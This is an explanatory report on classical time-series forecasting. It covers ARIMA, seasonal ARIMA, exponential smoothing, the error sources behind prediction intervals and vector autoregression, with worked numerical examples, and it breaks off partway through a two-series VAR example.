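# ARIMA, vector autoregression and STL decomposition: how classical forecasting models work and where they fail

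## What does it mean to forecast a series from its own past?

A time series is a list of measurements in date order, usually at equal intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a country's quarterly output. Forecasting a series from its own past means predicting later values from earlier ones, with little or no information about what causes them. Three standard tools for this are ARIMA, vector autoregression and STL decomposition. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is a statistical model that forecasts one series from a weighted sum of its recent values and recent forecast errors. Vector autoregression (VAR) is a statistical model that forecasts several series at once, each from the recent past of all of them. STL (seasonal-trend decomposition using loess, a local smoothing method) is a smoothing procedure that splits a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder.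 STL needs to be paired with a forecasting model to produce a forecast, and the University of New Mexico lecture slides *Some practical forecasting issues* list STL with ARIMA among the options for monthly and quarterly data.

Every forecast has an origin, the date when it is made from the T observations available, and a horizon h, the number of steps ahead it predicts. A shop that uses monthly sales up to December 2025 to forecast sales for March 2026 has a December origin and a horizon of 3. The same model can be good one step ahead and useless twenty steps ahead, so a claim about accuracy means little without the horizon.

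A point forecast is a single number. An interval forecast is a range with a probability attached, for instance a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. Both summarise the joint probability distribution of the future values given the past ones, which *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) calls the predictive distribution. According to course material from Çankaya University, the usual 95% interval is the point forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the forecast h steps ahead. That standard deviation often covers only the randomness that the model leaves unexplained. Januschowski and colleagues list four further sources of error: the parameter estimates may be off, the model may have the wrong form, the input data may be inaccurate, and the process may drift. An interval that leaves these out will usually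 be too narrow.

### Autocorrelation, white noise and stationarity

Past values help predict future ones only if the two are related, and the simplest measure of that relationship is autocorrelation. Duke University's *Notes on nonseasonal ARIMA models* (2014) define the autocorrelation at lag k as the correlation between a series and itself lagged by k periods. It ranges from −1 to 1. Monthly ice-cream sales would have a high autocorrelation at lag 12, because sales each July resemble those of the previous July.

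White noise is a series with a constant mean, a constant variance and no autocorrelation at any lag. The best linear forecast of it is always its mean. The autocorrelations estimated from a finite sample of white noise will not be exactly zero, so forecasters need to allow a margin around zero. The University of New Mexico's slides *ARIMA models* give this margin as about ±2/√T, where T is the number of observations, which is ±0.2 for 100 observations.

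Values in a series can be uncorrelated without being independent. Suppose a fair coin decides the sign of each value, and each value tends to be similar in magnitude to the one before. Every autocorrelation is then zero, and past values don't improve the point forecast. They do help set the prediction interval, which should be wider after a large value.

A series is weakly stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not depend on the date. Strict stationarity requires the whole joint distribution of any run of consecutive values to be the same wherever the run begins. A series can be weakly but not strictly stationary. Suppose its values are independent, drawn on even dates from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and set on odd dates by a fair coin flip to +1 or −1. Its mean, variance and autocorrelations never change, but its distribution changes every day. Forecasters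 who use linear methods mostly need only weak stationarity, because those methods use only means, variances and correlations.

OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, classifies the yearly count of Canadian lynx furs as stationary even though it rises and falls in strong cycles. The cycles have no fixed length, so nobody can predict the peak years far in advance. Monthly sales with a regular December rush are not stationary, because the mean in December differs from the mean in July.

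### Why the past needs some stability to be useful

Stability is necessary because a forecaster has only one history from which to estimate an autocorrelation. To estimate the link between one month and the next, the forecaster pools the pairs in the record (January with February, February with March, and so on) and treats them as repeated examples of the same relationship. If the relationship differs from pair to pair, the pooled estimate is an average of different relationships. If it holds throughout the record but changes the day after the forecast origin, the estimate describes the past well but doesn't help predict what comes next.

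*Econometric Forecasting of Climate Change* (Castle, 2024), following earlier work by the econometrician David Hendry, sets out four requirements for forecasting. First, the system must have regularities. Second, those regularities must be informative about the future. Third, the model must capture them, and fourth, it must leave out irregularities that might swamp them. White noise fails the first requirement, at least for a linear point forecast. An estimate distorted by one highly unusual month fails the fourth. The second is the most difficult because no test on past data can establish it.

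R-bloggers' *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?* points out that forecasters normally assume the way the environment changes will continue, and rarely assume that the environment itself is unchanging. Even a series that wanders without limit can follow a stable rule.

### Two series, one bounded and one not

The difference between a stable level and a stable rule shows up clearly in numbers. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, a simulation study of old and new forecasting methods, include a series that returns to a mean of 100:

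yₜ = 100 + 0.7 (yₜ₋₁ − 100) + εₜ

Here yₜ is the value at date t. The last term, εₜ, is the innovation, or shock, which is the part of the new value that the model cannot predict from the past. It is white noise with a standard deviation σ of 2. Each step keeps 70% of the previous distance from 100 and adds a new shock. A shock of 1 adds 0.7 to the next value, 0.49 to the one after, and about 0.014 to the value twelve steps after the shock. The autocorrelations fall in the same way, with 0.7 at lag 1 and 0.49 at lag 2.

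Replacing 0.7 with 1 cancels the 100s and leaves the random walk, yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, in which each value is the previous one plus a shock. Nothing pulls the series back toward 100, and each shock carries over in full to every later value.

If the first series has the same variance v at every date, taking variances on both sides of its equation gives v = 0.7² v + σ², so v = σ²/(1 − 0.7²) = 4/0.51 = 7.84. Its standard deviation is therefore 2.8, however long the series runs. For the random walk, the same step gives v = v + σ², which no v can satisfy, so its variance cannot be constant. Because the shocks are uncorrelated, their variances add, and t steps after a known starting value the walk has a variance of tσ². After 100 steps, the variance is 400 and the standard deviation is 20.

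Suppose both series stand at 106 at the forecast origin, that the forecaster knows the true equation, and that the shocks are normal. The forecasts then look like this:

| Horizon | Mean-returning series: forecast | 95% interval | Random walk: forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.2 | ±3.9 | 106 | ±3.9 |
| 4 | 101.4 | ±5.3 | 106 | ±7.8 |
| 12 | 100.1 | ±5.5 | 106 | ±13.6 |
| 100 | 100.0 | ±5.5 | 106 | ±39.2 |

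At one step the two intervals are identical, because only one shock falls between the forecast origin and the outcome. After that they diverge, and in the first series the interval stops widening almost immediately while the forecast settles at the mean. A forecaster who knew only the mean of this series would face an error variance of 7.84. Knowing the latest value as well cuts this to 4 at one step, a reduction of 49%. The reduction is about 6% at four steps and practically zero at twelve.

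In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry (2019) explain that forecasters can prove, among other results for a stationary world, that long-run intervals have a maximum width and that the expected value given the past has the smallest mean squared error of any forecast. They also warn that most formulas for these intervals assume that the model in use is the process that generated the data. The table shows what can happen when that assumption is false. If the series is actually a random walk and the forecaster uses the mean-returning equation, the 95% interval at twelve steps runs from 94.6 to 105.6 and contains the outcome only about 43% of the time. The opposite mistake is milder because the interval nearly always contains the outcome, though it is about two and a half times as wide as it needs to be.

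It is hard to tell a random walk from a stationary series by eye. Random walks typically show long stretches that look like trends, followed by sudden turns, though the next step is as likely to go down as up. Estimated autocorrelations help, since they fall off quickly for a stationary series and slowly for a random walk. In an OTexts example, the autocorrelations of Google's closing share price in 2015 fall off slowly, while the daily changes look like white noise. Only one autocorrelation of the changes lies outside the 95% limits, and a joint test of the first ten (the Ljung–Box test) gives a p-value of 0.637, so there is no evidence of correlation. Differencing, which replaces values with their changes, is useful because the changes follow a stable rule even though the level wanders.

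### The naive forecasts

The random walk also gives the simplest forecast in the field, called the naive forecast. If future changes are unpredictable and average zero, the best guess for every horizon is the latest value. The error at horizon h has a standard deviation of σ√h, which determines the width of the random-walk intervals in the table.

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the most recent value from the same season. With seasonal period m (12 for monthly data), the forecast for date T + h is the value at date T + h − m(k + 1), where k is the whole-number part of (h − 1)/m. A further set of slides from the University of New Mexico gives this formula. From an origin in December 2025, the forecasts for March 2026 and March 2027 are both the figure for March 2025, the latest March on record. The corresponding model is yₜ = yₜ₋ₘ + εₜ, a random walk from each season to the same season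 one cycle later. Its forecast error has a standard deviation of σ√(k + 1), where σ is the standard deviation of εₜ, so it is constant through the first year and about 41% higher throughout the second.

Neither method estimates any coefficients for its point forecast, so neither can go wrong by fitting noise. This makes them natural baselines for other models. If a model with a dozen parameters can't forecast more accurately than last year's figure, it isn't useful for that series at that horizon. Common error measures include this comparison by dividing a model's error by that of a naive forecast.

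### One model per series, or one model for many

A retailer with 48 months of sales for each of 1,000 products can fit 1,000 separate models, each on 48 numbers, or one model on all 48,000. Januschowski and colleagues call the first method local and the second global. ARIMA is usually local. The methods differ only in which data the parameters are estimated from, so a global model may still forecast each product from that product's history alone. A VAR uses the histories of several series together, but its coefficients apply only to those series.

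*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) proves that one model shared across a group of series is as general as a separate model for each, even when the series are not similar. Intuitively, a flexible enough function can respond differently to different histories, and so reproduce the separate models' forecasts. In practice, the approaches differ in how much complexity the data can support. A single series of forty-eight observations is enough to reliably estimate only a few coefficients, whereas a large collection of series can support a neural network with millions.

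Software for local models also usually re-estimates the parameters for each forecast, while a model shared across many series can be trained beforehand. In Januschowski and colleagues' example of weekly retail demand, automatic exponential smoothing (a family of methods that forecast from weighted averages favouring recent values) took around 30 milliseconds per series to select a model, fit it and produce a forecast. A neural network took about an hour to train on the whole collection, and then around 100 milliseconds per series to forecast.

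A pretrained forecasting model takes the second approach a step further. Its developers train a neural network on a large and varied collection of series, and other people then input the history of their own series and get a forecast without changing the model's parameters. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, describe this as a change in the order of operations, from estimating a model for each data set to supplying an existing model with the right context. Researchers call such models time-series foundation models, and they call using them without refitting zero-shot forecasting.

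Google Research released TimesFM-3, one of the current examples, on 31 August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, present it as a model that forecasts several series in one pass. It has about 330 million parameters, and Ebrahim and colleagues report that its training data contain more than a trillion time points, some of them synthetic. For each step it outputs nine quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, with the median as the point forecast, so the widest interval a user can read directly from the output is 80%. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), published on 15 October, describes a family of four models with 5 to 209 million parameters. The largest ranks first on three public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench.

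Pretrained models appeal to organisations with thousands of series because nobody has to build and maintain a model for each. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, written a few days before TimesFM-3 came out, Hyndman (2026) calls this a real shift in how forecasts are produced, but says it has not yet been shown to make them more accurate in general. Pretraining also does not remove the choice between the two columns of the table above. Given 48 values that end at 106, a pretrained model still has to produce a forecast that falls back towards 100 or one that stays at 106, using only those values and its fixed parameters.

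## How does ARIMA produce a forecast?

With ARIMA, the forecaster explicitly chooses between a return to the mean and a lasting shift by deciding how many times to difference the series before fitting the model. According to Duke University's notes, the forecast of the differenced series is a constant plus weighted sums of the series' last p values and the last q forecast errors. With d differences, this is an ARIMA(p,d,q) model. The orders are usually small, and in the notes' guidance for business data, p + q seldom needs to exceed 3.

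### Autoregressive terms

An autoregressive model of order p, or AR(p), is a regression of the series on its own last p values:

yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

Here c is a constant, the φs (phi) are coefficients, and εₜ is the innovation, with standard deviation σ. The mean-returning series from the previous section is an AR(1). Multiplying out its brackets gives yₜ = 30 + 0.7yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where 30 is the mean, 100, multiplied by (1 − 0.7).

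ARIMA produces a forecast by setting each future innovation to zero, its expected value, and using forecasts in place of any future values in the equation. Suppose the latest value is 110, the mean is 100, and each step keeps 70% of the distance from the mean. The next three forecasts are then 107, 104.9 and 103.4.

The same equation gives the size of the forecast errors. If the innovations at the next three dates are u₁, u₂ and u₃, the one-step forecast misses by u₁. The two-step forecast misses by u₂ + 0.7u₁, because 70% of the first innovation carries over, and the three-step forecast misses by u₃ + 0.7u₂ + 0.49u₁. The innovations are uncorrelated, so their variances add. With σ = 2, the error variance is 4 at one step, 4(1 + 0.49) = 5.96 at two, and 4(1 + 0.49 + 0.24) = 6.92 at three. The 95% intervals for the three forecasts are therefore ±3.9, ±4.8 and ±5.2. At longer horizons, the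 error variance levels off near 7.84, the variance of the series.

The variance levels off only because the effect of each shock dies out, as it must in a stationary autoregression. For an AR(1), the condition is −1 < φ₁ < 1. For an AR(2), OTexts gives the conditions as −1 < φ₂ < 1, φ₁ + φ₂ < 1 and φ₂ − φ₁ < 1. For any order, every root of the polynomial 1 − φ₁z − … − φₚzᵖ, real or complex, must lie outside the unit circle, meaning that its absolute value exceeds 1. The root for the AR(1) above is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the coefficient were 1, the root would also be 1, hence the term "unit root".

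### Moving-average terms

A moving-average model of order q, or MA(q), uses past innovations instead of past values:

yₜ = c + εₜ + θ₁εₜ₋₁ + θ₂εₜ₋₂ + …, up to lag q

The moving-average (MA) part of ARIMA uses past forecast errors to predict the next value. Despite its name, it does not smooth the series by averaging neighbouring values. In one of OTexts' examples, the constant c is 20 and the coefficient θ₁ (theta) is 0.8. If the latest value is 2 above its forecast, the next forecast is 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6. Every forecast after that is 20, because the equation uses only the previous step's error. An MA(q) model, which uses the last q errors, is stationary whatever its coefficients, and a shock has no effect after q steps.

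Nobody observes the innovations. Software reconstructs them by working through the record, forecasting each value from the earlier ones and keeping the error, which is called the residual. The reconstruction has to start from a guess, so it works only if the effect of the guess fades. For an MA(1) with a mean of zero, rearranging the equation gives

εₜ = yₜ − θ₁yₜ₋₁ + θ₁²yₜ₋₂ − θ₁³yₜ₋₃ + …

The weights on the distant past shrink only if −1 < θ₁ < 1, a condition called invertibility. For an MA(2), invertibility requires −1 < θ₂ < 1, θ₁ + θ₂ > −1 and θ₁ − θ₂ < 1, and in general the roots of 1 + θ₁z + θ₂z² + … must lie outside the unit circle. The lag-1 autocorrelation of an MA(1) is θ₁/(1 + θ₁²), which is 0.4 for both θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₁ = 2, so autocorrelations alone cannot distinguish the two models. Software reports the model with θ₁ = 0.5 because only that one is invertible.

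The sign of θ depends on the source. Duke University's notes use a minus sign for moving-average terms, following Box and Jenkins, the statisticians who made ARIMA a standard method. OTexts uses a plus sign, as this report does. A coefficient of 0.75 under one convention is −0.75 under the other.

A model can contain both kinds of term. OTexts fits one with p = 2 and q = 1 to Egypt's exports as a percentage of GDP from 1960 to 2017:

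yₜ = 2.56 + 1.68yₜ₋₁ − 0.80yₜ₋₂ − 0.69εₜ₋₁ + εₜ

A model with two autoregressive lags can produce cyclical forecasts, whereas forecasts from an AR(1) with a positive coefficient can only decay towards the mean. With these coefficients, the forecasts swing around a mean of about 20% of GDP, completing a cycle about every 17 years, and the swings shrink by about 10% a year.

### Differencing

Some series do not vary around a fixed mean. According to O'Reilly's *Linear Nonstationary Models*, a chapter from the textbook that Box and Jenkins began, many such series still behave much the same from one stretch to the next, apart from their level or trend. The chapter defines an ARIMA process as one whose dth difference is a stationary mix of autoregressive and moving-average terms. "Integrated" refers to reversing the differencing. The model forecasts the changes, and adding them to the last observed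 value gives forecasts of the level.

The whole model fits on one line with the backshift operator B, which moves a series back one step, so that Byₜ = yₜ₋₁ and (1 − B)yₜ is the first difference:

(1 − φ₁B − … − φₚBᵖ)(1 − B)ᵈyₜ = c + (1 + θ₁B + θ₂B² + …)εₜ

The random walk is ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant. If the latest value is 110, the forecast is 110 at every horizon. If the random shocks have a standard deviation of σ = 2, the variance of the forecast error h steps ahead is 4h.

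An ARIMA(1,1,0) with a coefficient of 0.5 applies an AR(1) to the changes, so half of each change carries over into the next. If the last two values are 108 and 110, the latest change is 2, and the next three forecast changes are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Adding these in turn to 110 gives forecasts of 111, 111.5 and 111.75, and later forecasts approach 112.

| Horizon | AR(1): forecast | Error variance | Random walk: forecast | Error variance | ARIMA(1,1,0): forecast | Error variance |
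|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 4 | 110 | 4 | 111 | 4 |
| 2 | 104.9 | 5.96 | 110 | 8 | 111.5 | 13 |
| 3 | 103.4 | 6.92 | 110 | 12 | 111.75 | 25.25 |
| Long run | 100 | 7.84 | 110 | rises by 4 a step | 112 | rises by about 16 a step |

All the variances in the table come from one formula. Let ψⱼ (psi) be the effect of a shock of size 1 on the series j steps later. The error variance at horizon h is then

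σ²(1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + … + ψₕ₋₁²)

For the AR(1), the effects are 0.7, 0.49 and so on, and their squares have a finite sum. For the random walk, they are all 1. For the ARIMA(1,1,0), a shock of 1 brings a further 0.5, then 0.25, so the effects climb through 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2. Each extra step eventually adds 2² × 4 = 16 to the variance. (Wold's theorem guarantees that any stationary series has weights of this kind, once its perfectly predictable part is set aside.)

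The number of differences, d, and the constant determine the shape of long-range forecasts. With d = 0, the forecasts settle at the mean. With d = 1, they level off if there is no constant and follow a straight line if there is one. With d = 2 and no constant, they also follow a straight line, but its slope depends on recent data instead of the average change over the whole record. Adding a constant when d = 2 produces a quadratic curve, which OTexts' software does not allow.

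These differences may not show up in short-range accuracy. In Duke University's notes, which compare several models fitted to 150 weeks of simulated sales, an ARIMA(1,1,0) with a constant has a root mean squared error of 1.38 and an ARIMA(0,2,1) has 1.37. Their one-step forecasts are practically interchangeable, but the ARIMA(0,2,1) extrapolates a flatter trend with much wider intervals. Unit-root tests, which help determine how many times to difference a series, therefore matter most for long-range forecasts.

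### Seasonal terms

A seasonal ARIMA model adds terms at multiples of the seasonal period m. The notation is ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)ₘ, where P, D and Q count the seasonal autoregressive terms, seasonal differences and seasonal moving-average terms. The seasonal factors multiply the ordinary ones. With one term of each kind and no constant, the equation is

(1 − φ₁B)(1 − Φ₁Bᵐ)(1 − B)(1 − Bᵐ)yₜ = (1 + θ₁B)(1 + Θ₁Bᵐ)εₜ

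The stationarity and invertibility conditions apply to the seasonal polynomials too.

The multiplication is easiest to follow in a smaller model. One of the processes that Ebrahim and colleagues simulate is an ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,0)₁₂ with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.5. Write wₜ for the change since the same month a year earlier. Multiplying out the two autoregressive factors gives

wₜ = 0.6wₜ₋₁ + 0.5wₜ₋₁₂ − 0.3wₜ₋₁₃ + εₜ

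Suppose a shop's monthly sales follow this equation, and its owner wants to forecast January 2026 sales using data through December 2025. Sales were up 10 units on the year before in December 2025, up 6 in January 2025, and up 8 in December 2024. The forecast rise from January 2025 to January 2026 is 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 6.6 units. If the shop sold 120 units in January 2025, the forecast is 126.6.

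The negative term prevents double counting. The rise of 6 in January 2025 included a carry-over of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 from December 2024. Only the remaining 1.2 was specific to January, and the model repeats half of that. Two coefficients control the whole equation, which reaches back 13 months in year-on-year changes, or 25 months in the original data.

### The Box–Jenkins cycle

To choose p and q by hand, forecasters follow a cycle that Box and Jenkins set out: identify a plausible model, estimate it, check it, and repeat if the check fails. They identify the model from two plots, one of the autocorrelations and one of the partial autocorrelations. A partial autocorrelation measures the correlation at a given lag after removing the effect of the shorter lags. For the AR(1) above, the autocorrelations shrink gradually as the lag grows, but the partial autocorrelation is 0.7 at lag 1 and zero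 at every longer lag, because earlier values don't improve a forecast that already uses the latest one.

In a pure AR(p), the partial autocorrelations cut off after lag p while the autocorrelations fade gradually. In a pure MA(q), the autocorrelations cut off after lag q and the partial autocorrelations fade gradually. If p and q are both positive, neither plot cuts off, and according to OTexts, the plots then don't help in finding the orders. For a seasonal model, the forecaster looks for the same patterns at lags m, 2m and 3m.

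Software usually estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, meaning that it searches for the values that make the observed data most probable. The result is close to minimising the sum of squared residuals. Extra coefficients almost always improve the fit, so comparing models requires a penalty for size. The corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc) is a common choice:

AICc = −2 log L + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(T − K − 1)

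L is the maximised likelihood, T is the number of observations, and K is the number of estimated parameters, including σ². A lower AICc is better. For the Egyptian exports, an ARIMA(4,0,0) fits slightly better than the ARIMA(2,0,1), with a log likelihood of −140.5 against −141.6, but its AICc is higher, at 294.7 against 294.3, because it has six parameters instead of five. The last term in the formula matters most in short series. With five parameters, it adds 1.2 for Egypt's 58 observations and would add 3.3 for a series of 24.

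AICc can't be used to choose d, the number of times the series is differenced. Differencing changes the data used to compute the likelihood, so AICc values for models with different d are not comparable.

OTexts applies the whole cycle to exports from the Central African Republic. The series declines overall, so the first step is to difference it once. The partial autocorrelations of the changes suggest an ARIMA(2,1,0), and the autocorrelations suggest an ARIMA(0,1,3). An automatic stepwise search picks an ARIMA(2,1,2), and a wider search picks an ARIMA(3,1,0). All four models have an AICc of about 275. The ARIMA(3,1,0) gives point forecasts close to those of a random walk, but its prediction intervals are much narrower.

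Near-ties like this are common. OTexts also compares 16 seasonal models of Australian corticosteroid sales on two years of held-out data, and the worst has a root mean squared error only 8% above the best.

### Checking the residuals

If a model has captured the linear dependence in a series, its residuals should look like white noise. Any autocorrelation left in them is information that the forecasts could have used. Duke University's notes recommend raising q if the residual autocorrelations spike at lag 1, 2 or 3, and raising p if the partial autocorrelations do. If the residuals look clean but the highest-order coefficient is less than twice its standard error, the notes recommend dropping that term. They also advise against mixing AR and MA terms without good reason, because the two can cancel each other out. When φ₁ = 0.7 and θ₁ = −0.7, for example, the same factor appears on both sides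 of the model's equation and cancels completely, leaving only white noise around a mean.

The Ljung–Box test sums the squared residual autocorrelations over several lags, each multiplied by T(T + 2)/(T − k) for lag k, and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom are the number of lags minus the number of autoregressive and moving-average coefficients, since fitting those coefficients removes some of the correlation. For the Central African ARIMA(3,1,0), the total over ten lags is 5.75 on 7 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.57, so there is no sign of leftover correlation. Without subtracting the three coefficients, the p-value would be 0.84, which would make the model look better than it is.

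### The automatic search

A company with thousands of products can't study plots for each one. Hyndman and Khandakar published the model search that most AutoARIMA software now follows in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (2008). They point out that even with p and q limited to at most 3, and P and Q to at most 1, there are 480 seasonal models, so fitting them all is often impractical.

The search first uses unit-root tests to choose d, the number of differences. For a non-seasonal series, it then fits four starting models, with (p,q) equal to (2,2), (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and keeps the one with the lowest score. It varies that model by changing p, q or both by one and by adding or removing the constant. When a variation scores better, the search repeats from that model, and it stops when none does. The seasonal version changes P and Q in the same way. The 2008 version scored models with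 the Akaike criterion without the small-sample correction, while the current version in OTexts uses the corrected form, AICc.

By default, the search limits p and q to at most 5, and P and Q to at most 2. The software also rejects any model with a root smaller than 1.001 in absolute value, since such a model is almost non-stationary or non-invertible and its estimates may be numerically unstable.

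The search can stop at a model that beats its neighbours but isn't the best overall. In the Central African example, the stepwise choice had the highest (worst) AICc of the four candidates, though by a trivial margin. Another limitation is that AICc measures fit to past data. *MetaARIMA* (Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares, 2026) instead learns from other series which orders tend to forecast well, and it beat AutoARIMA on seven of nine data sets.

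The automatic procedure only differences the data and chooses the orders. The forecaster still has to plot the data, deal with unusual values, decide whether to take logarithms, and check the residuals.

### Exponential smoothing as a special case

Simple exponential smoothing is older than ARIMA and looks different. Each new forecast is a weighted average of the latest value, with weight α (alpha), and the previous forecast, with weight 1 − α. If α is 0.3, the latest value is 110 and the previous forecast was 108, the next forecast is 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 108 = 108.6.

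A little algebra turns this into an ARIMA model. The previous forecast equals the latest value minus the latest error, so the new forecast equals the latest value minus (1 − α) times that error. In the example, 110 − 0.7 × 2 is again 108.6. The next observation is its forecast plus a new innovation:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + εₜ − (1 − α)εₜ₋₁

This is an ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant, with θ₁ = α − 1. Setting α to 1 removes the last term and leaves the random walk, so the naive forecast is a special case too.

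The equivalence is useful because it gives smoothing forecasts a prediction interval. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, distinguishes a forecasting method, a rule for computing a point forecast, from a model, which describes how the data arise. Smoothing is a method, and the ARIMA(0,1,1) is a model for which it gives the smallest mean squared error. In that model, each shock shifts all later values by α times its size, so the error variance at horizon h is σ²[1 + (h − 1)α²]. With σ = 2 and α = 0.3, the variance at twelve steps is 7.96, compared with 48 for a random walk. Chatfield considers it reasonable to use this formula without formally identifying a model, as long as the one-step errors show no obvious autocorrelation and the data have no trend or other feature that needs modelling.

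Other smoothing models with additive components have ARIMA equivalents. Holt's method, which adds a trend, corresponds to an ARIMA(0,2,2) model. Its damped version, in which the trend gradually flattens, corresponds to an ARIMA(1,1,2) model. Additive seasonal versions correspond to seasonal ARIMA models with many restrictions on their coefficients.

Exponential smoothing models with multiplicative errors, trends or seasonality are nonlinear, so they have no ARIMA equivalent. They suit series whose seasonal swings or random errors grow with the level. For monthly visitors to Australia, Hyndman and Khandakar's smoothing software selected a model with multiplicative errors and seasonality. To fit an ARIMA model to the same series, they took logarithms first. Stationary ARIMA models, such as the AR(1) that returns to 100, have no exponential smoothing equivalent, because every exponential smoothing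 model is non-stationary.

### What the usual intervals leave out

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the point forecast. It is exact only if the model's orders are correct, the parameters are known, and the innovations are normal with constant variance. These conditions rarely all hold. Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models may contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes.

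Treating estimated parameters as known makes the forecast interval too narrow, mostly in short series. For the AR(1) above with 24 observations, uncertainty about the mean alone increases the long-run error variance by about a fifth, so an interval that accounts for this would be about 10% wider. Chatfield says the effect is proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of observations, and may be important when T is below about 50.

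Wrong orders usually do more damage. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) describes a simulation of 10,000 series from an ARIMA(1,1,1), each with 90 observations for fitting and 10 for testing. When the software was given the orders and estimated only the coefficients, the intervals contained just under their nominal 80% and 95% of outcomes. When it also chose the orders, coverage was clearly lower and got worse with the horizon. The article suggests that mistakes in d may be the cause, which would explain the pattern because the number of differences determines whether the variance levels off or keeps growing. Chatfield gives a real example in which an AR(2) and an ARIMA(1,1,0) both fitted the data plausibly. The series rose sharply near the end and both models forecast it poorly, but the ARIMA(1,1,0)'s much wider intervals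 were more realistic.

Chatfield warns against calculating the h-step error variance as h times the one-step variance, which is correct only for a random walk. For other models, the result can be too high or too low. At three steps, this rule gives 12 for all the models in the table above, but the correct variance is 6.92 for the AR(1) and 25.25 for the ARIMA(1,1,0).

If the variance of the innovations changes over time, a formula with a single σ gives intervals that are too wide in calm periods and too narrow in volatile ones, even if their average coverage is right. If the variance rises with the level of the series, taking logarithms often fixes the problem. Exponentiating the interval's limits returns them to the original units and preserves its coverage, but exponentiating the point forecast gives a biased estimate of the mean. If the logarithms are normal, the result is the median,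 which is lower than the mean.

Non-normal innovations mainly affect the tails. When extreme shocks are more common than under a normal distribution, a 95% interval tends to be too short. When the shocks are skewed, it is too short on one side and too long on the other. One remedy is to simulate future paths by drawing at random from the model's residuals, which replaces the normal distribution with the observed one but still requires the residuals to be uncorrelated. Chatfield prefers to keep the simple formula but report 90% or 80% intervals, which depend less on the extremes.

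These calculations also assume that the process stays the same during and after the record. A change within the record can make the intervals too wide instead of too narrow. Suppose a random walk of 100 steps contains one extra jump of 10σ. The jump adds about 100σ² to the sum of the squared changes, and so about σ² to their average. This roughly doubles the estimated variance and makes the intervals about 41% wider than they would be without the jump.

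## How does a vector autoregression forecast several series together?

A vector autoregression (VAR) models several series together, whereas ARIMA models one at a time. The economist Christopher Sims proposed it as an alternative to the large macroeconomic models of the 1970s, some of which had hundreds of equations.

### Sims's objection to the large models

The builders of those models chose the variables for each equation separately and relied on the omissions to distinguish cause from effect. For example, if weather affects the supply of grain but not the demand for it, a change in the weather shifts only supply, and they can infer from the resulting prices and quantities how demand responds to price.

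In *Macroeconomics and Reality*, Sims (1980) called this use of omissions "incredible". Households decide together how much to spend, save and work, so a variable that affects one of these decisions should in principle affect them all. Expectations make the problem worse. A frost in Brazil reduces the supply of coffee, but it can also raise demand if American shoppers read about it and stockpile coffee before the price rises. Model builders also treated many variables, without good reason, as determined outside the economy. One version of the FRB–MIT model of the US economy had more than 90 such variables, including federal spending, which partly responds to economic conditions.

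Sims accepted that the large models still produced useful forecasts. A forecast needs a stable relationship between past and future values, whatever causes it, and even a false restriction can reduce forecast errors by leaving fewer coefficients to estimate. He proposed letting every variable depend on the past values of all the variables, and testing economic theories only after fitting the model. As an example, he fitted a model with four lags to six quarterly series (money, output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices) for the United States and West Germany. In both countries, the results contradicted the common assumption that wages and prices respond to the rest of the economy without affecting it.

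### The equations and how to fit them

With N series and p lags, the model is

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

Here yₜ is a column of the N values at date t, c is a column of constants, and each A is an N × N matrix of coefficients. The entry in row i and column j of A₁ is the weight on the previous value of series j in the equation for series i. The column εₜ contains one innovation for each series. Innovations at different dates are uncorrelated, but those in different series at the same date may be correlated. If N is 1, the model is an ordinary AR(p).

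Each equation is a regression on a constant and the same lagged values, so software can fit the equations one at a time by least squares. Fitting regressions jointly usually gives more precise estimates when their errors are correlated, but it makes no difference in a VAR because every equation has the same variables on its right-hand side, according to the textbook chapter *Vector Autoregressive Models for Multivariate Time Series*. If the forecaster sets some coefficients to zero, other methods may give more precise estimates (Lütkepohl, 2015, *Vector Autoregressive Models*).

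Forecasters usually choose the number of lags with an information criterion, as they do for ARIMA. The Akaike criterion for a VAR is

log det(Σ̂ₚ) + 2pN²/T

where Σ̂ₚ is the covariance matrix of the residuals with p lags, and its determinant measures their overall size. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with log T, which penalises extra lags more heavily in all but the shortest series. In OTexts' *Vector autoregressions*, a model of US consumption and income has five lags if the corrected Akaike criterion chooses and one lag if BIC does. OTexts generally favours BIC for VARs because the other criterion tends to pick too many lags. In this case, however, the one-lag model leaves significant autocorrelation in the consumption residuals and the five-lag model does not, so the residuals still need checking.

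### A two-series example

Household spending and income can affect each other. OTexts gives the example of Australia in December 2008, when the government made cash payments to households. Retailers reported strong sales, and incomes then rose.

Let xₜ be the growth of spending and zₜ the growth of income, both measured in percentage points above or below their averages, so that no constants are necessary. Suppose they follow

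xₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁ + 0.2zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

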